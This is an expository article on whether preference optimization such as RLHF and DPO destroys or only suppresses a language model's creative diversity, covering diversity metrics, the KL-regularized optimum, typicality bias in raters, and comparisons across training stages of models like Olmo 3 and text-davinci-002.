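# Whether preference optimization destroys a language model's creative diversity or only suppresses it

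## What "lost" and "suppressed" mean, and how diversity is measured

To build the language model behind a chat assistant, a developer first trains a base model to continue text of every kind. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. The result is called an aligned model, though the name doesn't imply that its values are good. Aligned models are much easier to use than base models, but they repeat themselves. In an example from *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an aligned model answers five separate requests for a joke about coffee with the same joke: "Why did the coffee file a police report? Because it got mugged!" When the prompt instead asks for five jokes at once, each with its probability, the list includes jokes about a latte in therapy and a cold brew on a gap year.

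Researchers call this mode collapse, meaning that the model has concentrated its probability on a few of the many acceptable responses. They disagree about what happened to the other responses. Zhang and colleagues hold that aligned models keep much of their variety and that a better prompt brings it out. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, conclude that the collapse is in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and that changing how people use the model cannot repair it by itself. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, suspect that the base model was already narrow. Part of the disagreement is about evidence. The rest arises because researchers measure different things and call variety "gone" or "still there" without defining either term.

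### A model as a distribution over responses

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product, with one factor for each token given everything before it:

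$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

For every prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses. Asking the same question five times draws five samples from that distribution.

Training that changes each token's probability only slightly can make a model repeat the same output much more often, because the probabilities multiply. In an invented example, a 20-token joke whose tokens each have probability 0.9 comes up 12% of the time, and the chance that five draws all produce it is about one in 38,000. If training raises each token's probability to 0.99, the joke comes up 82% of the time, and all five draws produce it in more than a third of trials.

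Whoever runs the model can also change these probabilities without training, usually by adjusting the temperature. Values above 1 flatten the next-token probabilities, and values below 1 sharpen them.

### What each stage of training works on

Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers release a copy of the model after every stage of training. Karouzos and colleagues report that the base model of the 7-billion-parameter version was trained on 6 trillion tokens of text, then on another 100 billion from a second mixture. Throughout, the model was trained to give high probability to the token that actually came next. If the training text contains many different coffee jokes, the model does best by spreading its probability over them roughly in proportion to how often each appears.

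Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), also called instruction tuning, keeps the same next-token objective but trains the model to imitate example answers to instructions. For the "Think" line of Olmo 3, which writes out its reasoning before answering, the examples were about 2.3 million reasoning traces from only two other models. The "Instruct" line started from the fine-tuned Think model and was trained further on about 2.2 million examples from a wider set of sources. SFT doesn't involve ranking answers, but it can still make a model's output less varied if the examples are alike.

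Preference optimization works on comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters choose between responses to the same prompt, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to score well on it. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a survey, writes the goal as maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

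where $r$ is the reward, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen reference model. The term with $\beta$ is the KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the reference. Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same goal without a reward model: it takes pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Olmo 3 used roughly 200,000 pairs for Think and 260,000 for Instruct.

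Many developers add reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, such as maths problems with known answers or programs that must pass tests. An automatic check replaces the raters. In Olmo 3, this stage used about 105,000 prompts and no KL penalty. This training doesn't directly reward or penalise coffee jokes, but it changes the same weights that produce them.

Saying that "alignment made the model repetitive" blames several kinds of training at once, and only one of them, preference optimization, uses preferences between two answers.

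### Ways for variety to remain

Suppose an aligned model never tells the latte joke when someone asks it for a coffee joke. In what sense could the model still contain the latte joke?

A response that a model has stopped producing almost always still has some probability, because standard models give every token, and therefore every finite text, a probability above zero. Knowing that the probability is above zero is therefore of little use, and its size matters more. A response with a probability of one in a thousand has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a thousand draws. At one in a million, the chance is 0.1%. For this reason, *The Invisible Leash* (2025) uses "empirical support", meaning the responses a model produces within a fixed number of samples. On one puzzle task, a model that had gone through long reinforcement learning on checkable tasks solved 28% of the questions at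 the first attempt, against 4% for the model it started from. With 1,024 attempts per question, the trained model solved 30% and the original solved 40%. Training had made the usual solutions far easier to get and put some others out of practical reach, presumably without setting any probability to zero.

A more useful sense is that another prompt or sampling setting gets the aligned model to produce the latte joke, and others like it, often enough and well enough for practical use.

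A model may also represent something internally that no prompt brings out. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) found this for facts in *Inside-Out*. They put about 1,700 questions to three instruction-tuned models, sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activations whether an answer was right. If the right answer was not among the samples, they added it. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. Similarly, a model's activations might mark an unusual plot as a good one even if the model never writes it. But a story has no correct answer to train the classifier on. The experiment also included no base models, so it does not show whether post-training hid those facts or pre-training never made them easy to produce.

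From here on, variety is *suppressed* if the aligned model can still produce it at usable quality with its current weights, given another prompt, another sampling setting or a small change to its internal activations. It is *lost* if recovering it requires new training or the base model's weights. If a classifier can detect a trace of the variety but nothing can turn that trace into text, the variety counts as lost.

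Suppression is easier to show than loss, because it takes only one prompt that works, while after a hundred failures the next prompt might still succeed. "Lost" therefore means only that nobody has yet found a way to recover the diversity. The literature also has no agreed threshold for "usable", which could fall anywhere between one good unusual story in ten draws, enough for most writers, and one in a million, too few for any.

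Preference optimization can also destroy some diversity and suppress the rest. For poems in one model family, Zhang and colleagues report that their prompt retains about two thirds of the base model's diversity, which leaves a third to explain. Even a full recovery of the score would not prove that the same poems came back. Karouzos and colleagues make a related point about opinions. Their measures can show that a distribution has narrowed, but not which perspectives dropped out.

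### Narrowness that was there from the start

Calling diversity "lost" or "suppressed" assumes that the base model had it to begin with, and it may not have. Fortier and colleagues gave a base model with no post-training the opening of a metaphor about time, preceded by the words "Sure! Happy to help." The model compared time to a river in 87% of its completions. If this result is typical, post-training moved the model toward a kind of response that already had little variety, rather than destroying or hiding variety.

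*The Alignment Tax* (2026) offers evidence against the inheritance view. It compares Qwen3-14B before and after post-training, using ten answers from each version to each of 200 questions, and groups the answers by their overlap in two-word sequences. The base model's ten answers fell into 9.26 groups on average and the aligned model's into 3.58. The paper attributes the drop to alignment rather than pre-training. Since it compares only the models before and after all of post-training, the drop could come from SFT, preference optimization or both. Results on model size also fit poorly with the inheritance view. According to *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), base models become more diverse as they grow, while the gap between them and their post-trained versions can widen.

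These results need not conflict, because a base model's diversity depends on the prompt. The same model may produce varied text when it continues a web page full of jokes and monotonous text when it continues the transcript of a polite assistant. A claim that an aligned model lost something therefore has to specify which of the base model's distributions it should have kept.

### Measures of diversity

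Researchers measure diversity by drawing several responses to each prompt, computing a score for each set, and averaging the scores over prompts. The sets are small. Karouzos and colleagues use 16 responses per prompt, Zhang and colleagues use 30, and Fortier and colleagues use 50 in their comparison of training stages.

The oldest measures count words. The simplest divides the number of different n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words) in the set by the total number of n-grams. Long texts repeat words whatever they are about, which lowers this ratio, so Karouzos and colleagues instead divide by the number of different n-grams that random draws from the vocabulary would give.

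Measures of meaning need an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For $K$ responses with vectors $e_1, \dots, e_K$, the mean pairwise distance is

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

This is what most papers in this field mean by semantic diversity. The Vendi score is $\exp(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i)$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the $K \times K$ matrix of the same cosines, divided by $K$. It ranges from 1, when all the responses are identical, to $K$, when no two have anything in common. *The Vendi Score* (2022) describes it as the effective number of dissimilar items in the set, so twice as many distinct kinds of response give twice the score.

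Counting words and comparing meanings can give opposite verdicts. Here are two sets of three metaphors, with made-up cosines to keep the arithmetic short.

| | One idea in three wordings | Three ideas in one wording |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | Time is a river. / Hours flow past like water. / We drift downstream through our days. | Time is a river. / Time is a thief. / Time is a landlord. |
| Different words ÷ all words | 15 ÷ 15 = 1.00 | 6 ÷ 12 = 0.50 |
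| Cosine of each pair (assumed) | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Vendi score (from 1 to 3) | 1.34 | 2.59 |

By word counts, the three rivers are twice as diverse as the river, the thief and the landlord. The same thing happens with real models. When Karouzos and colleagues had Olmo 3 write stories, the n-gram score rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished Think model, while the mean pairwise distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The aligned model's wording was more varied, but its stories were more alike. The 9.26 groups in *The Alignment Tax* call for caution for the same reason, since a method that sorts by shared word pairs puts two paraphrases of one answer in different groups.

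The mean pairwise distance also has a weakness that matters for detecting mode collapse, because it can give the same value to a few responses repeated many times and to many distinct responses that are somewhat similar. If ten responses consist of two unrelated jokes, each told five times, 25 of the 45 pairs join different jokes, so the mean distance is 0.56. Ten different jokes with a cosine of 0.44 for every pair have the same mean distance. The Vendi score is 2 for the first set and 6 for the second, which is much closer to how a reader would judge their diversity.

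Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 measures of this kind. They built series of datasets that increased one aspect of diversity in known steps (the number of topics, the evenness of their shares or the distance between them) and checked whether each measure ranked the datasets correctly. Mean pairwise distance did about half as well on real text as on simulated data, and they advise against using it, although it is the most common choice. The Vendi score did better (an average rank correlation of 0.77), and a measure called graph entropy did best (0.88). The ranking of the measures also changed with the embedding model. Each dataset held 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, so the results apply only loosely to a set of 16 short stories. Still, small differences in mean pairwise distance are weak evidence of a difference in diversity, and a Vendi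 score computed from the same embeddings does not independently confirm them.

People can rate diversity directly, but this is expensive. Zhang and colleagues had annotators judge how similar pairs of responses were, and agreement was high for stories (0.87) and jokes (0.86) but only moderate for poems (0.54).

### Why nonsense scores well

None of these measures accounts for the quality of the responses. A set of random word strings can score higher than ten decent stories because the strings share few n-grams and have no common subject that would make their embeddings similar. Milder failures can also raise the score, such as a base model drifting off topic or an aligned model producing incoherent sentences at a very high temperature. Post-training removes some of this unwanted variety.

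When a task has a checkable answer, researchers can separate real narrowing from the loss of incorrect responses. Karouzos and colleagues computed diversity once over all responses and once over only the correct ones. On IFEval, a test of instructions with checkable constraints, 83% of the drop in diversity remained among the correct responses, so most of it was real narrowing. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% remained, so most of the lost diversity had come from the base model's mistakes. Stories have no such check, and the best available substitute is a human or automatic judge. An automatic judge preferred the aligned Olmo models' stories to the base model's in over 97% of comparisons. This suggests that a good part of the base model's diversity was bad writing, but the win rate doesn't measure how much.

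A model's outputs can also be too diverse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) sets a target distribution, such as the answers people give in a survey, and compares how often two draws from the model match with how often two draws from the target do. Too many matches count as mode collapse and too few as over-dispersion. Nobody has a target distribution for coffee jokes, so researchers use the base model as a stand-in, which has the problems with prompts described above.

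### What each kind of test can show

A test for suppression has to exclude variety that comes from outside the model, such as ideas the experimenter puts in the prompt. If the experimenter asks for a joke about a latte in therapy and the model writes one, that is little evidence of what the model would come up with unaided.

The diversity can also come from the base model. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) proposes a decoding method that combines a base model and an aligned model while they generate text. This may well produce better stories, but a method that uses the base model's weights cannot show that the aligned model kept any diversity of its own. If post-training had left the aligned model with only one joke, the combination would still tell varied jokes, because the base model would supply them. The same objection applies to averaging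 the two models' weights and to steering an aligned model with a vector computed from its base model.

Retraining has a similar problem, since the new data can supply the variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that more fine-tuning data brings a model closer to its target distribution, but we would expect this whether the variety had been lost or suppressed. Changing a stage of post-training from the outset, however, gives evidence about what reduces variety. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* does this for SFT. The model learns in pre-training to write short descriptions of what a text is about, and SFT then leaves those descriptions out of its training signal, which preserves their variety.

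| Kind of test | What success would show | What failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the model before and after each stage (success: diversity drops at one stage) | That stage, with its data and coming after the earlier ones, narrowed the output. Whether the variety is lost or suppressed stays open. | The stage is not to blame in that model, for those prompts. |
| Prompting a base model to answer like an assistant (success: its answers narrow) | Some of the narrowness predates post-training. | Post-training brought the narrowness in, or the prompt imitated an assistant poorly. |
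| Giving the aligned model another prompt | The variety was suppressed, provided the prompt did not contain the ideas. | Those prompts do not work. Others might. |
| Changing temperature or another sampling setting | The variety was suppressed, if quality holds. If quality falls, the score may reflect noise. | Reshaping next-token probabilities is not enough. Prompts might still work. |
| Activation steering: adding a vector to the aligned model's activations as it writes | The variety was suppressed, if the vector comes from the aligned model alone. | That vector does not work. |
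| Reading the activations with a classifier | The model represents the variety. Whether it can write it stays open. | A simple classifier finds no trace. |
| Combining the aligned model with the base model's weights | The base model has the variety. Nothing follows about the aligned model. | The way of combining them is poor. |
| Fine-tuning the aligned model on varied data | The model can produce variety after new training. A very fast return from very little data hints at something left over. | Some evidence for a deep loss, unless the training was too short or the data too narrow. |
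| Changing a post-training stage from the outset | The usual form of that stage causes at least part of the narrowing. | The cause lies elsewhere, or the change was too weak. |

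## Theory: what preference optimization does to a distribution of responses

Researchers can derive a short formula for how preference optimization would change a model's responses if the training worked perfectly. Most theories of why aligned models repeat themselves start from this formula, but they differ on which part of it causes the repetition. Real training follows the formula only loosely.

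### The distribution that training aims at

For a prompt $x$, the goal of RLHF is to find the model $\pi$ that maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

This is the objective from the previous section in compact form. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own responses, and it is zero when the two models give every response the same probability.

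Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built DPO on the known solution to this problem:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \cdot \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The best possible model multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. At $\beta = 0.1$, an extra 0.1 of reward multiplies a response's probability relative to other responses by 2.7, and an extra 0.5 multiplies it by 148.

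To see why nothing can beat $\pi^*$, solve this equation for $r$ and substitute the result into $J$. That gives an identity, which *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also states:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So $J$ reaches its maximum only at $\pi^*$.

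With finite rewards and a positive $\beta$, every response that the reference model could produce keeps some probability at the optimum, because the exponential of a finite number is always above zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this and concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. That conclusion is too strong, because mode collapse also depends on how small those probabilities become.

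The reweighting is reversible, which is a better reason to say that the optimum deletes nothing. Anyone who knew the rewards could multiply each probability by $\exp(-r/\beta)$, rescale, and get the reference distribution back. In theory, then, ideal preference optimization suppresses variety without destroying it. The formula also applies to each prompt separately, so the distribution for "tell me a joke" can be very narrow without the distribution for another request being narrow. This leaves room for remedies that change the request, such as verbalized sampling.

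### How a taste for familiar text sharpens the distribution

So far the reward could be anything. Zhang and colleagues argue that human raters put a particular flaw into it. Psychologists have found that people like things more after repeated exposure, and that text which is easy to process strikes them as truer and better. If raters have the same tendency, a reward model trained on their choices will learn it too. Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

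$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the response really is, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the typicality bias. The reference model's log-probability is a proxy for familiarity, because a base model gives high probability to text that resembles much of what people have written. The noise term $\epsilon(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalized.

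Putting this reward into the formula for $\pi^*$ produces a factor of $\exp(\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}} / \beta)$, which is just $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$. Together with the $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ already there, this gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Among responses of equal quality, the last factor is the same for all of them and only $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\gamma}$ matters. Without typicality bias, $\gamma$ is 1 and these responses keep the proportions they had in the reference model. With any positive $\alpha$, the common ones gain at the expense of the rare ones. The effect is like lowering the temperature, except that it acts on whole responses and not on single tokens. (Whether raising the temperature can undo it is a question for the sampling experiments.)

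Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating and computed each response's average log-likelihood per token under two base models. Then they fitted a regression to predict which response in each pair raters found more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An increase of one standard deviation in a response's log-likelihood advantage over the other response raised its odds of being rated more helpful by 42% to 47%. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave lower estimates of $\alpha$, 0.46 and 0.49.

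They also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and scored them with five smaller base models. The models gave the preferred response a higher probability in roughly 52% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

This is decent evidence that raters' choices correlate with typicality, and weaker evidence that raters chose responses for being typical. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and clear writing may be easier to predict. The check on the four other datasets doesn't control for correctness. Matching on correctness also makes more sense for factual questions than for jokes and poems, where the theory matters most.

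Replacing the human raters with models would probably not remove the bias. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one of the four datasets. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) also cites a 2024 finding by Wataoka and colleagues that when model judges seem to favour their own writing, they are actually favouring text they can predict easily, whoever wrote it.

### Four equally good jokes

Suppose a reference model generates one of four coffee jokes of equal quality: the police-report joke with probability 0.4, an espresso joke with 0.3, the cold-brew joke with 0.2 and the latte joke with 0.1. The table shows the results of Zhang and colleagues' formula with $\alpha = 0.57$ and different strengths of the KL penalty.

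| | γ | Police report | Espresso | Cold brew | Latte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| β = 1 | 1.57 | 0.479 | 0.305 | 0.161 | 0.054 |
| β = 0.1 | 6.7 | 0.866 | 0.126 | 0.008 | 0.00008 |
| β = 0.01 | 58 | nearly 1 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻³⁵ |

At $\beta = 0.1$, the latte joke comes up about once in 12,500 draws, even though no rater judged it to be worse. Five requests in a row all produce the police-report joke 49% of the time, compared with 1% for the reference model.

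These numbers are only illustrative, because the effect of a given $\beta$ depends on the scale of the reward, and 0.57 comes from a regression on HelpSteer ratings, not from any particular developer's reward model.

The units are a bigger problem, because the regression used the *average* log-likelihood per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. If raters respond to the average, a joke of $n$ tokens has $\gamma = 1 + \alpha/(n\beta)$. For four jokes of 20 tokens each, at $\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma$ is about 1.29 instead of 6.7, and the probabilities become 0.44, 0.30, 0.18 and 0.07. The same measured bias could therefore mean near-total collapse or slight sharpening, depending on whether its effect grows with the length of the response, which the HelpSteer test doesn't settle.

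Sharpening also acts on exact texts rather than ideas, so it favours ideas that have one stock wording. Suppose two jokes each have a total probability of 0.5, but the first always appears in the same words while the second has ten equally likely wordings. With $\gamma = 2$, the first joke's probability rises to 0.91. This fits the coffee jokes well but not the stories, because sharpening should make the wording more uniform along with the ideas. In Olmo 3's stories, as the previous section described, the wording became more varied while the meanings converged, so something other than sharpening must have contributed.

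### Explanations that blame the algorithm

Zhang and colleagues present typicality bias as an alternative to explanations that blame the training algorithm. Those explanations use the same formula for $\pi^*$ but blame a different part of it.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, take the ratio of two responses' probabilities at the optimum. $Z(x)$ cancels, leaving

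$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the higher-reward one ends up more than $10^{43}$ times as likely at $\beta = 0.001$, a value they describe as commonly used. This can happen without typicality bias, because a reward model almost never gives two jokes exactly the same score, and even a meaningless difference is enough to make one far more likely than the other.

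If the rewards are exactly equal, as they are for correct answers to a maths problem, the last term is zero and the responses keep their ratio from the reference model for any value of $\beta$. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure too, because they want every good response to end up with high probability. That is stricter than the standard used here, which is whether the model keeps the reference model's variety. By this standard, a model that tells the latte joke 10% of the time before and after training has lost no variety.

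The equation also gives the extra reward an unusual answer must have to become as likely as a common one. At $\beta = 0.1$, the latte joke's reward must be 0.14 higher than the police-report joke's. If the reward contains typicality bias with $\alpha = 0.57$, the latte joke's true quality must be 0.93 higher.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, put the blame on the reference model. They ask whether a model's answers match the spread of human preferences. Suppose 70% of people prefer apples to oranges, the reward captures this perfectly, and the reference model already picks apples 80% of the time. At $\beta = 1$, the optimum multiplies the two:

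$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.7}{0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3} \approx 0.90$$

After preference optimization, a model's choice between two responses reflects the reference model's preference as well as the raters'. When the reference model's probability of choosing one response over the other is close to 0% or 100%, the minority choice practically disappears, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse. They sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and found that the reference probabilities were often that lopsided. They suspect that length is responsible, since a longer text's probability is the product of more token probabilities. If so, many of these imbalances reflect differences in length and are weak evidence of which opinions or ideas the model favours.

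Xiao and colleagues removed the reference model from the objective by replacing the KL penalty with a term that rewards spreading probability over responses. In theory, this makes the model match human preferences exactly. In practice, OPT-1.3B produced gibberish, because most possible strings of tokens are meaningless and the new term favoured those as well. Restricting the term to text that is plausible under the reference model fixed this. Their measure of mismatch with the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

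GX-Chen and colleagues keep the penalty and raise the reward for good but unlikely responses, so that training favors all good responses equally. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts and tested it on creative questions. Ordinary reinforcement learning barely changed the number of distinct kinds of answer (4.0 before, 3.9 to 4.0 after), while the new reward raised it to between 4.1 and 4.6. Semantic diversity fell from 0.22 to 0.19 with either reward. Ordinary training caused little collapse in this experiment, so the new reward had little to correct.

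The theories can all be right, because the formula allows a biased reward, a small $\beta$ and a skewed reference model at the same time. They differ in which joke they predict will survive. Typicality bias favours the joke that the base model already told most often, while magnified reward differences favour whichever joke the reward model scores highest, typical or not. As *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out, collecting more preference data would not remove either effect, because neither comes from having too few comparisons.

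Another common explanation for lost diversity is the direction of the KL divergence. When the divergence is averaged over the model's own responses, it heavily penalizes responses the target excludes, but only lightly penalizes omitting responses the target contains. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that this makes training settle on one kind of answer. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the intuition comes from models too simple to match their target. A flexible model can match it exactly, and then the direction doesn't affect where training ends. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers the case where the network cannot represent the ideal distribution. A small $\beta$ then pushes training towards policies that give nearly all their probability to a single valid answer. It is unclear how often real language models are in that position.

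### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula describes the exact optimum, but no developer trains a model that far. By the identity for $J$, a model's KL divergence from $\pi^*$ can equal its shortfall from the best score divided by $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.001$, a shortfall of 0.01 allows a divergence of 10, which is large. Two models with almost the same score can therefore differ greatly in how varied their responses are.

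Stopping training early can preserve variety, because the model starts as the reference model and may not move far from it. Xiao and colleagues note that early stopping reduces the bias they describe but cannot remove it as long as the target itself is biased.

Imperfect training can also remove responses that the exact optimum would keep. Removing a response that has probability $q$ at the optimum, and sharing its probability among the rest in proportion, lowers $J$ by $-\beta \log(1-q)$, or about $\beta q$ when $q$ is small. For the latte joke at 0.00008 and $\beta = 0.1$, this is 0.000008 units of reward. Even if there were no typicality bias and the latte joke kept its full 10%, removing it would lower $J$ by only about 0.01. Every response keeps a nonzero probability at the exact optimum, but the objective barely penalizes losing a rare one during training.

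A small experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that this happens. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. At the optimum, the ratio between the two numbers' probabilities should be the same as in the starting model. But across a range of $\beta$ values, all but one of the standard runs ended up producing only one number. Most settled on 1, which the starting model preferred. The formula could explain those runs if the preference was strong enough, but not the few that apparently settled on 2. A likelier cause is chance during training. If one number happens to come up more often, it gets more reward, becomes more probable, and then comes up even more often.

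Some developers omit the KL penalty, as in the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3, and the formula for $\pi^*$ then no longer applies. If one response has the highest reward, the optimal policy always gives that response. When several responses tie for the highest reward, every mixture of them scores equally well, so the objective does not correct a model that drifts towards one of them by chance. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to collapse to maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each reward by the current probability of the outcome, so that rare successes count for more.

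DPO has a different weakness. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Only the gap between the two responses matters. Both can become less likely, provided the rejected one falls faster, and the loss doesn't determine where the freed probability goes.

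Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unintentional Unalignment* that DPO can sharply lower the probability of the preferred response. They trained small models with DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers that became more likely. In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals to unsafe prompts, and its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. The preferred response tends to lose more probability when the model represents the two responses similarly, as it would with a pair of similar jokes. The lost probability could spread over many other jokes or concentrate on one, so this displacement doesn't always reduce variety. But it does make the formula a poor guide to the distribution DPO produces.

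*ECHO* (2026) describes a case where the probability does become concentrated. In its experiments, preference optimization shifted the final hidden state, the vector from which a model computes its next-token probabilities, by about the same amount for preferred and rejected responses. A shift common to both nearly cancels in the loss, but it can still make one token more probable than all the tokens the base model would have chosen. Generation then collapses, even though the model still ranks new pairs of responses correctly. Across runs, models that ranked better tended to receive lower scores from an external judge (a correlation of −0.78). Penalizing the shift prevented the collapse, at up to three times the original training budget. This failure is cruder than repeating one good joke, and neither typicality bias nor a small $\beta$ would predict it.

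Finally, the formula takes the reference model as given. Zhang and colleagues treat it as the base model. In the standard procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, it is the model after SFT. If typicality means probability under the base model, the optimum is then proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha/\beta}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

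Responses that SFT made rare are already rare when preference optimization begins. If SFT cuts the probability of the latte joke from 10% to one in a million, even flawless preference optimization with an unbiased reward will leave it near one in a million.

The formula doesn't predict whether SFT will do this. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, SFT minimizes the KL divergence in the other direction, averaged over the training examples, which penalizes a model for missing anything the examples contain. In principle, the model's responses should therefore be as varied as the examples. Karouzos and colleagues find that in the Think line of Olmo 3, where the examples came from only two other models, most of the drop in semantic diversity had happened by the end of SFT.

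## Comparisons of models at each stage of post-training

If a developer publishes a copy of the model after every training stage, researchers can ask each copy for the same stories and see where the variety drops. Few developers do this, so researchers have often had to compare a finished commercial model with whatever earlier model they could get. In one influential comparison of this kind, researchers blamed the wrong training method for the drop.

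### How RLHF got the blame

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) compared davinci, OpenAI's original GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, a later model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The post was written by a researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture who uses the name Janus. When Janus asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 kept replying that there is no one answer, often with a probability above 99% for the next token. When Janus rewrote sentences in the middle of the reply, the text that followed usually fit the change but gradually returned to the same ending, once word for word.

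Random numbers made the effect easier to measure. Asked for an integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97. If training had only sharpened the base model's distribution, as typicality bias predicts, the favourite should have been 42. (This argument is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on a different base model, code-davinci-002.)

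At least some of the missing numbers were only suppressed. When the prompt imitated a Python session that calls a random-number function, text-davinci-002 produced a fairly flat distribution, flatter than davinci's. But picking a number is much easier than inventing a plot, so the result may not carry over to stories.

The post became a famous example of RLHF's effects, and its original title ended with "due to RLHF". Janus removed those words after hearing from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model. Replies under the correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, quote OpenAI's later description of the method as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on answers written by people and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7.

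That doesn't fully rule out preference training as a cause. Fine-tuning on only the top-rated outputs already trains the model on raters' tastes. Jan Leike of OpenAI also said the rated outputs came from "a mix of previously trained models". If some of those models had been through RLHF, SFT could have trained text-davinci-002 to repeat the answers they gave most often.

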